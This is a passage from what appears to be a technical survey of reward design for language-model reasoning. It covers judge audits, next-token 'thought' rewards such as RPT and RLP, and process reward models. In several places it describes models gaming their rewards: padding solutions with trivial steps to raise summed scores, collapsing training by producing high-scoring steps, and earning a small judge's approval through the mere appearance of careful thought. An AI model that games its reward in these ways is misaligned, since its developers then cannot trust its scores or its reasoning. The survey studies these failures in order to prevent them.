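An audit should compare the judge with people on responses from both the starting model and the trained one, because over-optimization appears as the responses change. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 75 percent of pairs before training and 60 percent afterwards. With 400 pairs each time, the standard error of each figure is about 2 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. A reward model can also be checked against the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response about 73 percent of the time when the score gap is near 1. If they do so only 60 percent of the time, the scores are overconfident.

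Some of a judge's errors are easier to find with deliberately constructed pairs. Presenting the same two responses in both orders shows whether the judge favours whichever comes first. Padding an answer without adding information tests for a bias toward length. Tan and colleagues found that their judge at first favoured continuations that felt complete over ones that fit the context, and training on pairs of good and deliberately spoiled text helped correct this. An auditor should also include invented facts, repetition and strings of harmless nonsense, since a judge that checks only for unsafe content will pass the nonsense.

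A judge that was not used in training should evaluate the finished model. During training, a model from another developer can reasonably stand in for human judges, though it may share some errors with the training judge. Plotting both judges' scores against KL divergence shows when the training judge's score keeps rising while the other's levels off. At that point, people should compare the latest checkpoint with an earlier one.

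## Rewarding thoughts that help predict ordinary text

Some methods use real text to score a model's reasoning, much as feature matching uses it to score a model's writing without a checker or a judge. The model reads part of a document, writes a thought, and then predicts what comes next. Because the next words are known, the training procedure can measure how much the thought improved the prediction and make helpful thoughts more likely. If this works, a model can practice reasoning on almost any document, even one with no checkable question.

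Eric Zelikman and colleagues published an early version, Quiet-STaR, in 2024. Their model wrote a short thought at each position in a text and was trained with reinforcement learning to favour thoughts that made the following words more likely. Two methods from 2025 use much longer thoughts at fewer positions.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), in which the model writes a chain of thought and then predicts how the text continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the continuation and 0 otherwise. A prediction can cover several tokens, but it must end at a token boundary in the text. For example, if "Electric force grows with charge" is followed by "size and decreases", the predictions "size" and "size and" both earn 1, while "magnitude" earns 0. The model writes eight responses at each position, and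 GRPO uses their rewards to update the model.

Many tokens are obvious without any thought, so RPT skipped positions that were easy to predict. These were the positions where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had low entropy across its 16 most likely next tokens. The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions.

Despite its name, RPT did not pretrain a model from scratch. It started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Training ran for 1,000 steps with 256 positions each. These are the percentages of next tokens predicted correctly on held-out problems, at positions above three levels of entropy:

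| | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no thought | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Starting model, after a thought | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| RPT, after a thought | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

RPT's model scored 3 to 4 points higher than the starting model did when predicting directly, and roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter model that also predicted directly. The starting model did very badly when it reasoned before predicting, so RPT partly taught the model how to do an unfamiliar exercise.

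The practice also improved results on other tasks, though by less than the headline figures suggest. With both models reasoning, RPT raised the score on MMLU-Pro from 68.9 to 71.1 percent and on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, from 36.1 to 39.0 percent. Dong and colleagues also report gains of about 22 and 7 points over the 32-billion-parameter model, but their scores show that these are the gaps to the 14-billion-parameter model answering without reasoning.

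RPT's model also did better after further training with a checker:

| Model | Before checker training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| With more next-token training | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| With RPT | 56.3 | 58.3 |

The low scores in the middle row probably come from training a reasoning model on text without long reasoning, so they don't show that RPT is a good use of the problems. A more informative baseline would have used a checker to score final answers to the same competition problems. The test also had only 200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points if the model answers each one once.

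### RLP and the information-gain reward

RLP, from Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, measures how much a thought changes the probability of the true token. Most of its developers work at NVIDIA. A slowly updated copy of the model predicts the token without thinking, and the reward for a thought $c$ is

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log p_{\text{slow}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

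In an example from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, the next token in a passage about how plants, algae and bacteria make food is "sunlight". The model's thought is that this process relies on energy from the sun. Suppose the slow copy gives "sunlight" a probability of 0.10, and the model gives it 0.25 after the thought. The reward is then $\log(0.25/0.10)=0.92$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A misleading thought that lowered the probability to 0.05 would get a reward of −0.69 nats.

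RLP needs no checker because it computes its reward from the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the text. It can therefore compute a reward at any position, even when the model's best guess is wrong. With RPT, the model learns nothing from a token when all eight responses predict it incorrectly, so it learns less from difficult tokens.

Each update moves the slow copy 0.1 percent of the way toward the current model. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that this lag discourages reward hacking. In the published algorithm, however, the copy has no effect on the updates. RLP samples several thoughts at the same position, subtracts their average reward and multiplies the result by $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of thoughts. Here are four thoughts for the "sunlight" example:

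| Probability of "sunlight" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 0.05 | −0.69 | −1.23 |

If the copy had given "sunlight" a probability of 0.50, every reward would be 1.61 lower and the advantages would be the same. Rewarding the log-probability alone would therefore train the same model, though the copy is useful for monitoring whether thinking helps.

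Training therefore also reinforces the least harmful thought when every thought makes the prediction worse. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show that this raises the average reward in expectation, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ever predict better with thinking than without it.

### RLP's gains and its baselines

The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages. Although RLP could reward every token, the researchers picked one at random in each document and sampled 16 thoughts there. The objective had no next-token loss. The baseline used ordinary next-token training on the same text, and "post-trained" means that the models then had identical fine-tuning and checker training. Scores are in percent:

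| Benchmark | Original | Next token | RLP | Next token, post-trained | RLP, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| MATH-500 | 48.5 | 57.5 | 58.5 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 54.2 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 36.5 |
| Minerva | 15.3 | 19.0 | 21.2 | 26.1 | 27.8 |
| MMLU | 50.1 | 42.0 | 56.1 | 59.0 | 61.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.2 | 27.8 | 34.6 | 39.9 | 42.4 |
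| GPQA | 25.3 | 26.3 | 28.3 | 29.3 | 33.3 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP's average score was 19 percent higher than the original model's and 17 percent higher than the baseline's, in relative terms. They calculated their mathematics averages by dividing the sum of five scores by six, but correcting this only reduces the 17 percent lead to 16 percent. RLP beat the baseline by about one point on mathematics. Most of its lead came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, partly because next-token training lowered the baseline's MMLU score by 8 points.

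NVIDIA's summary calls this baseline compute-matched, but it matched only the number of tokens read. A smaller experiment made the fairer comparison. RLP trained on 170 million tokens from Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of reasoning questions. Counting the tokens in its thoughts, the researchers estimated that this took as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, and they trained a baseline on that much text. The averages were:

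| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.2 |
| Next token, 170 million tokens | 35.0 |
| Next token, 6 billion tokens | 38.0 |
| RLP, 170 million tokens | 43.4 |

RLP still led by 5.3 points with 1/35 of the text. The estimate probably understates how much compute RLP uses, because it counts each thought token once, but RLP has to both generate the token and train on it.

For a larger test, the researchers took a checkpoint of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano after 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP for another 250 million tokens. The resulting model averaged 61.3 percent, compared with 42.8 for the same model after ordinary training on 20 trillion tokens. MMLU rose from 54.1 to 78.8, but AMC 2023 fell from 70.6 to 57.2. After both models had the same post-training, RLP's lead shrank to 2.8 points. On the science tests averaged over four samples per question, the baseline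 scored higher, at 66.9 to 64.8. RLP also raised the average of Qwen3-14B-Base from 60.7 to 65.0.

The Nemotron model is unlikely to have learned a quarter of the MMLU answers from so little text. It probably knew many of them already, and RLP taught it to reason before answering or to present its answers in a form the scoring program could read. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) separates these effects for models trained with checkers by comparing the benchmark's usual method of finding answers with a fixed one. The same comparison would help explain RLP's gains.

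Thought length made the largest difference in RLP's other tests on Qwen3-1.7B. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the average score rose from 34.0 to 42.2 percent, and doubling the limit added almost nothing. With a limit of 512 tokens, the average fell to 24.7 percent, and with 64 to 11.5, probably because the model had learned to cut its reasoning short on test problems too. Using 4 thoughts per position instead of 16 lowered the average by less than a point, and a KL penalty did not help.

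Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with RPT. On the same competition problems, RPT averaged 41.7 and RLP 43.4, although RPT rewarded many more tokens. When both methods used the same amount of computation and rewarded the same number of tokens, RPT averaged 35.7 and RLP 42.9. The first result suggests that RPT can work on a model without R1's training. The results are weaker evidence for ranking the two methods, because RLP's developers ran the comparison.

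*LoopRPT* (2026) applies RPT to models that refine an internal state several times before each prediction, instead of writing their thoughts as text. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) describes these methods as an effective warm-up for later reinforcement learning, but proposes training on reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards instead.

### Predicting a whole sentence

Exact matching penalizes good predictions that are worded differently from the original text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RLPT, a Tencent method in which the model reasons and then predicts the next sentence. A judge model gives a score of 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the beginning of the true continuation. In a second task, the model fills in a missing sentence using the text on both sides.

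At first, the judge required the prediction to match exactly one sentence. This worked poorly because some sentences contain a single formula while others contain most of a solution, and the model often wrote more than one sentence. Accepting a prediction that matched the beginning of the continuation, whatever its length, made training more stable and led to longer responses and better mathematics scores.

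The models needed fine-tuning on instructions before they could do the task. These are their scores before and after RLPT:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 → 59.4 | 34.7 → 36.2 | 16.7 → 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.8 → 80.8 | 59.7 → 64.8 | 31.3 → 39.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 → 83.0 | 64.9 → 68.3 | 45.5 → 47.5 |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. The Llama model's score rose from below chance to slightly above it, so its large gain may only mean that it learned to give a readable answer more often.

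On AIME 2024, RLPT raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20.6 to 27.2 percent. Checker training alone raised it to 27.6 percent, and using the two in sequence raised it to 29.9 percent. The mathematics training data included selected questions and answers, so these gains did not come from ordinary text alone. RLPT's gains are also harder to interpret than RLP's because the comparison doesn't include next-token training on the same data.

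### Making a reference answer more likely

The same kind of reward also works on questions with a known answer that no program can check. The model writes its reasoning, and training replaces its answer with the reference answer $a^*$ and computes how likely the model finds it:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(a^*\mid x,c)$$

Some methods use the probability of the reference answer as the reward instead of its logarithm, but this fails on long answers. If a 200-token proof has a probability of 0.5 per token, its total probability is about $10^{-60}$. A thought that raises each token's probability to 0.51 leaves the reward almost at zero, whereas the log-probability rises by about 4 nats. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends log-probabilities for long references for this reason.

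Rewards based on log-probabilities are sensitive to small changes in wording, though. *RLPR* (2025) gives the example of a three-token answer whose first token has a probability of 0.01 after one thought and 0.05 after another, perhaps because of a synonym. The other two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 both times. The answer's log-probability differs by 1.61 between the two thoughts, but its average token probability, which *RLPR* uses as the reward, only changes from 0.54 to 0.55.

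*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) uses the log-probability and also adjusts the credit for each token of the thought. It compares the token's probability when the prompt reveals the answer with its probability under a frozen reference model without the answer. Tokens that fit the answer better get more credit. In the best setting, this adjustment can change a token's advantage by at most 10 percent. An unrestricted version made training unstable.

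They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 21,204 mathematics and general questions. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Reward | Mathematics and science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Correct or incorrect | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0 | 37.0 |

The log-probability reward helped on general questions but made no difference in mathematics and science. GeneralThinker did better than the plain log-probability reward in mathematics and science, but much of that gain came from AMC 2023 and GPQA. Its 10-point lead on AMC 2023 amounts to four problems, and its GPQA score of 20.5 percent is still below chance.

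### When thoughts disappear

The most critical test of these rewards comes from Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on short mathematics answers, which a program can check, and on long proofs and instruction responses, which it can't. The Llama results for mathematics and proofs were:

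| Training | MATH, greedy | MATH, sampled | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, tokens per thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Correct or incorrect | 42.7 | 41.4 | – | – |
| Probability of the answer | 44.2 | 41.4 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 43.3 | 34.7 | 3.04 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning without thoughts | 14.4 | 10.0 | 3.04 | 5 |

On short answers, the log-probability reward matched checker rewards under greedy decoding. It did worse with random sampling, probably because it teaches a model to spread some probability over every plausible answer. On proofs, the thoughts shrank to almost nothing, and the result was the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

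Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the original models gave reference answers lower probabilities after longer thoughts, which would push training toward shorter ones. Penalizing short thoughts or adding a stronger KL penalty kept the thoughts long but made results worse. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the models to answer after a thought also kept the length stable, but performance only matched fine-tuning. In an earlier study, a related reward beat fine-tuning on long answers after training for about ten times as long.

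Ordinary text resembles long proofs more than short mathematics answers, so this result suggests that RLP could have the same problem, but doesn't establish it, because the objectives differ. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained the model directly on the reference answer, which let it improve while abandoning its thoughts. RLP updates only the thoughts and rewards one token at a time. A direct test would measure whether RLP's thoughts still improve predictions on new text late in a long training run, and how many tokens the thoughts contain by then.

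### Whether the signal is global

Even when a thought is 2,000 tokens long, its reward may depend on only the next token of the text, so it isn't necessarily a global signal. If one guidebook continues "These berries are" with "toxic to dogs" and another with "toxic to everyone", RLP's reward at "toxic" is the same for both. So is RPT's, unless the model predicts more than one token. RLPT's reward can differ because its judge compares whole sentences. A reward based on the probability of a reference answer can also differ, because that probability depends on every token in the answer.

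RLP therefore scores a long thought by its effect on one token of real text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, averaged over all positions, the expected reward equals the reduction in per-token cross-entropy compared with the copy that doesn't think. *Diversity or Precision* (2025) says that without the thought, such training becomes analogous to standard pretraining. Like next-token training, RLP rewards the model for predicting a false statement if the text contains one.

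A model can still learn a long calculation from a reward on a single token. On the path-star task, the model could trace the path back from the goal in its thought and receive a reward for predicting the correct first node. It would first have to produce a useful trace by chance, and checker training has the same difficulty with hard problems.

### Easy tokens, guesses and prior training

**Easy tokens.** Most words can be predicted without a thought, so training on them could waste computation or teach the model to produce empty thoughts. RLP's reward partly addresses the second problem. If the slow copy already gives the true token a probability of 0.95, no thought can earn more than 0.05 nats, compared with 2.30 for a token at 0.10. RLP doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, so these small rewards lead to small updates. However, it still spends computation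 generating the thoughts. RPT avoids most of this by filtering out low-entropy tokens, but entropy is also high where the choice of word is arbitrary. In one of RPT's sample thoughts, the model considers whether "we can go over some" will continue with "steps", "examples" or "methods".

**Guesses and leaks.** That sample thought considers which phrases are common, so it is partly a guess about wording. RLP's "sunlight" thought also ends by naming its prediction. The thought can't leak the answer, because the model writes it before seeing the next token, and a logarithmic reward makes blind guessing a losing strategy. Suppose the model names "sunlight" in 10 percent of its thoughts and then gives it a probability of 0.9, but gives it only 0.01 after naming something else. The average reward is

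$$0.1\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.9\log\frac{0.01}{0.1}=-1.85$$

Naming a word is therefore rewarded only if the reasoning improves the guess. RPT does not penalise confident errors more heavily, since every wrong guess receives zero reward. Leaking the answer is a greater concern for GeneralThinker, which uses the answer to assign credit within a thought. Piao and Park acknowledge that their signal may favour words that reveal the answer or match its format.

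**Prior training.** RPT started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, so its results can't show that the method creates reasoning. RLP partly addresses this by using base models, but two of its three are Qwen3 models, which Piao and Park avoided because they consider such models typically specialized for reasoning. RLPT's Llama model provides useful further evidence, but its clearest gain was on GPQA, where it had started below chance.

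RLP's results across different texts raise a similar doubt. After 200 steps, the average score was 43.4 percent with reasoning questions, 42.1 with web data and 41.7 with academic papers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that RLP finds a useful reasoning signal in any kind of text. Another explanation is that brief training on any text brings out a habit of long reasoning that the model already had. A control run that shuffled the rewards among the thoughts at each position would help distinguish these explanations. If scores still rose almost as much, the reward for predicting text would explain little of the improvement.

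## Rewarding the steps of a solution

A checker and RLP each give one reward for a whole stretch of reasoning, including any correct steps before a mistake. A process reward instead scores one step at a time. It usually comes from a process reward model, which takes the problem and the solution so far and estimates whether the latest step is correct.

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether such scores improve training enough to be worth producing. The answer depends on who labels the steps, how training combines the scores, and whether the model can raise its score without reasoning better.

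### Cutting a solution into steps

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and 4 loose pencils, and half of all the pencils are red. Calculating the number of red pencils takes three obvious steps: 3 × 12 = 36, 36 + 4 = 40 and 40 / 2 = 20. Longer reasoning rarely divides so neatly, so developers use a rule to split it into steps. The simplest rule treats every line as a step. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, prompt the model to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and split the text at those labels. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first fine-tune the model on solutions in a fixed format so that a program can find each claim.

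Developers use step scores in two ways. To rank finished answers, they sample several solutions and keep the one with the best scores. The model that wrote the solutions stays the same, so a scoring error costs one bad choice. In training, the scores become rewards, and the model learns to write whatever earns them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, give the usual objective for a solution with $K$ steps as the expected sum of its step rewards:

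$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k\right]$$

An outcome reward is the special case where only the last term can be nonzero. A model that ranks solutions well can still provide a poor training reward, because training can over-optimize that reward.

### The first comparisons

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of training on solution steps and training on final answers, using the GSM8K school mathematics problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained faulty reasoning. Training on final answers alone gave about as few wrong answers as training on steps, with far less labelling. To get the reasoning right as well, they needed step labels or a reward model that imitated those labels. Their systems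 cut wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8 percent to 12.7 percent, and faulty reasoning behind right answers from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

Training on final answers can also teach a reward model to judge steps. In one result, a reward model trained only on final answers agreed better with people's step labels than with the final-answer labels. On simple arithmetic, checking the steps is probably the easiest way to predict whether the answer will be right.

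Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used a stronger model and harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers. The process reward model scored a solution by the probability that every step was correct. When it picked the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, the solution it chose was correct on 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4 percent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 percent for majority voting.

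The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with matched data, using their large process model in place of human labellers. Step labels again gave better results. However, all of these experiments used the step scores only to rank finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Labels from sampled completions

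Few developers can pay for 800,000 human labels. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues replaced human labeling with sampling. To label a step, a model completes the solution several times from that point. Under the simplest rule, the step counts as good if any completion reaches the known answer. A softer version scores the step by the share of completions that do. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions.

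The labels were good enough to help in training. Reinforcement learning with Math-Shepherd's step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. Using an outcome reward model instead raised the scores to 81.8 and 31.3 percent.

But completions measure whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. Suppose the first step of the pencil problem is 3 × 12 = 38. The model may correct the error in a later step, or a second error may cancel it. If each completion has a 20 percent chance of recovering, the wrong step has an 83 percent chance that at least one of eight completions succeeds and gives it a good label. A correct step in a very hard problem, where only 2 percent of completions succeed, has a 15 percent chance of getting a good label. The softer label doesn't fix this, since the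 wrong step still scores higher, at about 0.2 compared with 0.02.

The ProcessBench benchmark shows how weak such a scorer can be. The scorer must find the first wrong step in each solution or recognize that there is none, and its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on solutions with and without errors. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 31.5 for the Math-Shepherd model, which found 14 percent of the first errors on the hardest problems. A later 7-billion-parameter model trained on OpenAI's human labels scored 56.5, and o1-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI that was simply asked to judge the solutions, scored 87.9. The first two scorers differ in more than their labels, so the gap between them can't be attributed to label noise alone.

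### Sums, averages and minimums

Even accurate step scores can reward the wrong behaviour if training adds them up. Suppose a four-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Its third step is almost certainly wrong, but its sum of 2.9 beats that of a sound three-step solution. This table also shows the effect of adding five trivial steps, such as restating the question, with scores of 0.95 each:

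| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps | 2.70 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Four steps, one wrong | 2.90 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The same, with five trivial steps | 7.65 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Summing the step scores lets a model raise its reward by adding unnecessary steps. Averaging reduces this problem, but trivial steps can still dilute a mistake. The product and the minimum both keep the score of a faulty solution low. The product also lowers the scores of long solutions, because twenty steps with scores of 0.98 multiply to only 0.67. The minimum avoids this, but a single step wrongly given a low score then determines the reward for the whole solution.

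Cheng, Xiong and colleagues tested this in *Stop Summation* (2025). When they trained on summed step scores, the model learned to produce high-scoring steps and training collapsed almost at once. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst remaining step. It achieved results comparable to training with checker rewards in 30 percent of the training steps. The best model also used checker rewards on a tenth of the problems, which further reduced reward hacking.

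Rewards based on the average step score have also done poorly. Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on a reward that combined this average with the correctness of the answer. Each model's average score across eight mathematics benchmarks was 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than that of a model trained with plain GRPO. The combined reward also gave every token in a solution the same advantage, so it didn't distinguish wrong steps from correct ones.

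### Rewarding progress

Another way to discourage padding is to pay for the change a step makes. Let $V_k$ be the chance of reaching the right answer after step $k$. The reward for the step is

$$r_k=V_k-V_{k-1},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k=V_K-V_0$$

Suppose the chance of solving the pencil problem starts at 0.6. A correct multiplication raises it to 0.8, restating the question leaves it there, and a wrong addition lowers it to 0.1. Each step's reward is the change in that chance, so the rewards are 0.2, 0 and −0.7. Their sum is the final chance minus the starting chance, because the intermediate values cancel. Extra steps therefore add to the total only if they raise the chance of success, and making a mistake and then fully repairing it adds nothing. The reward doesn't measure whether a step is correct, since a true but useless statement gets 0 and an error that happens to help can get a positive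 reward.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues used this reward in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). They measured the chance of success with a separate "prover" model that continues the solution. If the model in training acts as its own prover, progress on average adds no information beyond the outcome reward. A prover that always succeeds or always fails doesn't help either, because no step changes its chance of success. With a suitable prover, reinforcement learning produced models over 6 percent more accurate than those trained with outcome rewards, and it needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

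Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, apply the idea to questions about long documents. The model keeps a list of evidence, which it edits by adding passages, linking them or dropping them. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model reads the question and the current list $E$, and its average loss $\ell(E)$ on the tokens of the right answer gives the list a value:

$$V(E)=\frac{\ell(\varnothing)-\ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}$$

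Suppose the loss is 2.0 with no evidence and falls to 1.6 when the model adds a useful passage, which raises the value from 0 to 0.2. Adding a misleading passage then raises the loss to 1.8 and lowers the value to 0.1. Dropping that passage returns the value to 0.2. The three steps change the value by 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1.

Two passages may be useful only together, in which case adding the first would earn nothing under a reward based purely on progress. MAVEN therefore bases 40 percent of the reward for adding a passage on how much value the final list would lose without it. MAVEN also normalizes and weights each type of action separately, so the rewards for adding a passage and then dropping it may not cancel out. Gao and Marttinen limit the number of actions to prevent endless loops.

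These are the overall scores on LongBench v2, a test of long-document questions, in percent:

| Reward | Llama 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.9 | 38.0 | 43.7 |
| Final answer | 32.0 | 38.8 | 43.5 |
| Final answer and overlap with the correct passages | 33.0 | 40.1 | 44.6 |
| MAVEN | 36.6 | 43.5 | 48.8 |

The model trained on final answers alone didn't use an evidence list, so some of MAVEN's lead over it may come from the list itself. A better comparison is a version of MAVEN that computed its rewards only from the final list. It did substantially worse than the full method, which suggests that scoring each edit matters. MAVEN needs the right answer to compute every reward, so it still requires questions with known answers.

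### The case for outcome rewards

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 and gave them up. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they explain that intermediate steps are hard to define in general reasoning and hard to check for correctness. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale. They also argue that a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more resources and complicates training. They found such models useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

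Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards as the number of steps grows. The proof assumes coverage, which means that the training data already includes the kinds of steps that good solutions take, often enough to learn from.

A theorem by Liu and colleagues seems to contradict this. In a tree of possible solutions with $H$ steps, where few paths are correct, they show that outcome rewards need on the order of $2^H/H$ samples, while rewarding the correct part of failed solutions needs on the order of $H$. For 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 52,000 samples compared with 20. Both results can hold because the tree lacks coverage. If each of the 20 steps is a choice between two branches and only one path is right, a model choosing at random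 finds it about once in a million attempts, so the data contains almost no good solutions.

The value of partial credit therefore depends mainly on whether the model already succeeds sometimes. If it does, outcome rewards can separate good steps from bad ones over many samples. If it almost never does, partial credit could help a great deal, provided the scorer can identify which part of a failed solution is sound. Liu and colleagues' idealized tree leaves out the mistakes a real scorer makes.

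### Checking steps by rule

Checking steps with a deterministic program avoids several of DeepSeek's objections, because the program has no learned errors for the model to exploit. Kim and colleagues call their version verifiable process supervision (VPS) and tested it mainly on chess. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis covers three moves and includes, for instance, whether each move captures a piece, how play would continue and how likely the player is to win. During reinforcement learning, a program checks these claims against the rules and the results of the chess engine Stockfish. It also checks that the model chooses the move with the highest chance of winning according to its own analysis.

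The reward is a weighted average of the rewards for different claims, with more weight on claims the model still gets wrong. The model learned to recognize checks, so the weight on claims about checks fell from 14 to 5 percent within 20 training steps. Predicting how play would continue remained difficult, so its weight rose to 24 percent.

In this table, accuracy is the share of positions where the model found the best move, and consistency is the share where its choice matched its own analysis:

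| Model | Training | Accuracy | Win-rate error, in points | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Demonstrations only | 21.2 | 31.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | With outcome rewards | 53.4 | 45.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | With VPS | 53.6 | 21.8 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Demonstrations only | 21.5 | 34.6 | 97.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | With outcome rewards | 54.1 | 73.2 | 31.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | With VPS | 54.5 | 28.6 | 98.5 |

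Step checks left accuracy almost unchanged but made the reasoning much more reliable, similar to what Uesato and colleagues had found with human labels. The same happened on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Outcome rewards and VPS both gave about 76 percent accuracy, but 91 percent of the arithmetic steps were correct with VPS, compared with 66 percent with outcome rewards.

The chess figures somewhat exaggerate the damage from outcome rewards. Kim and colleagues count a missing win-rate claim as an error of 100 points, so a model that stops writing such claims appears very inaccurate. VPS also trains directly on the qualities that the table measures. The drop in consistency is harder to dismiss, because it means the Llama model usually chose a move that its own analysis didn't favour.

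Kim and colleagues also trained a model with GPT-4o-mini judging its reasoning. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o rated the judge-trained model 2.2 and the VPS model 3.4, and Gemini 3 Flash rated them 2.6 and 3.5. The judge-trained model often wrote as if thinking out loud, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini had rewarded the appearance of careful thought. Using the judge also lengthened training by about 25 percent.

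These ratings assess the written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which model played better chess. Raters who value clear, complete analysis may also favour VPS's fixed format, whatever the source of the reward. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a small judge can reward the wrong style than that rules produce better players.

### Using only the first error

Most reasoning can't be checked by an engine the way Stockfish checks chess moves. Liu and colleagues' method, VPPO, uses a learned scorer, but only to find the first error in a failed solution, which it takes to be the first step with a score below 0.8. The tokens before the error get a reward of 0.5 and those after it get 0. In a solution with the right answer, every token gets 1. The method then subtracts the group's average from each reward.

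Suppose four attempts all fail, and in each one the sound, rewarded part makes up half the tokens. The average reward per token is 0.25, so the sound tokens have an advantage of 0.25 and the rest have −0.25. GRPO would get no training signal from this group. If three of the four attempts succeed, the average is about 0.81, and even the sound part of the failed attempt would get a negative advantage. For the instruction-trained model, Liu and colleagues raised such negative advantages to zero.

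Their motivation was that failed solutions contain a lot of good work. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88 percent had at least one correct step, and on average the first third of the steps was sound. They also had a model continue from the sound beginnings of its own failed solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME that it had failed 32 times. For 8 of the 30 problems, at least one continuation succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model got as many as 1,024 new attempts at each problem, 32 from each of up to 32 beginnings. A model with a 0.3 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 91 percent chance of failing 32 times in a row, but a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts.

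The training results are more direct. These are average accuracies over eight mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Average step score added | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
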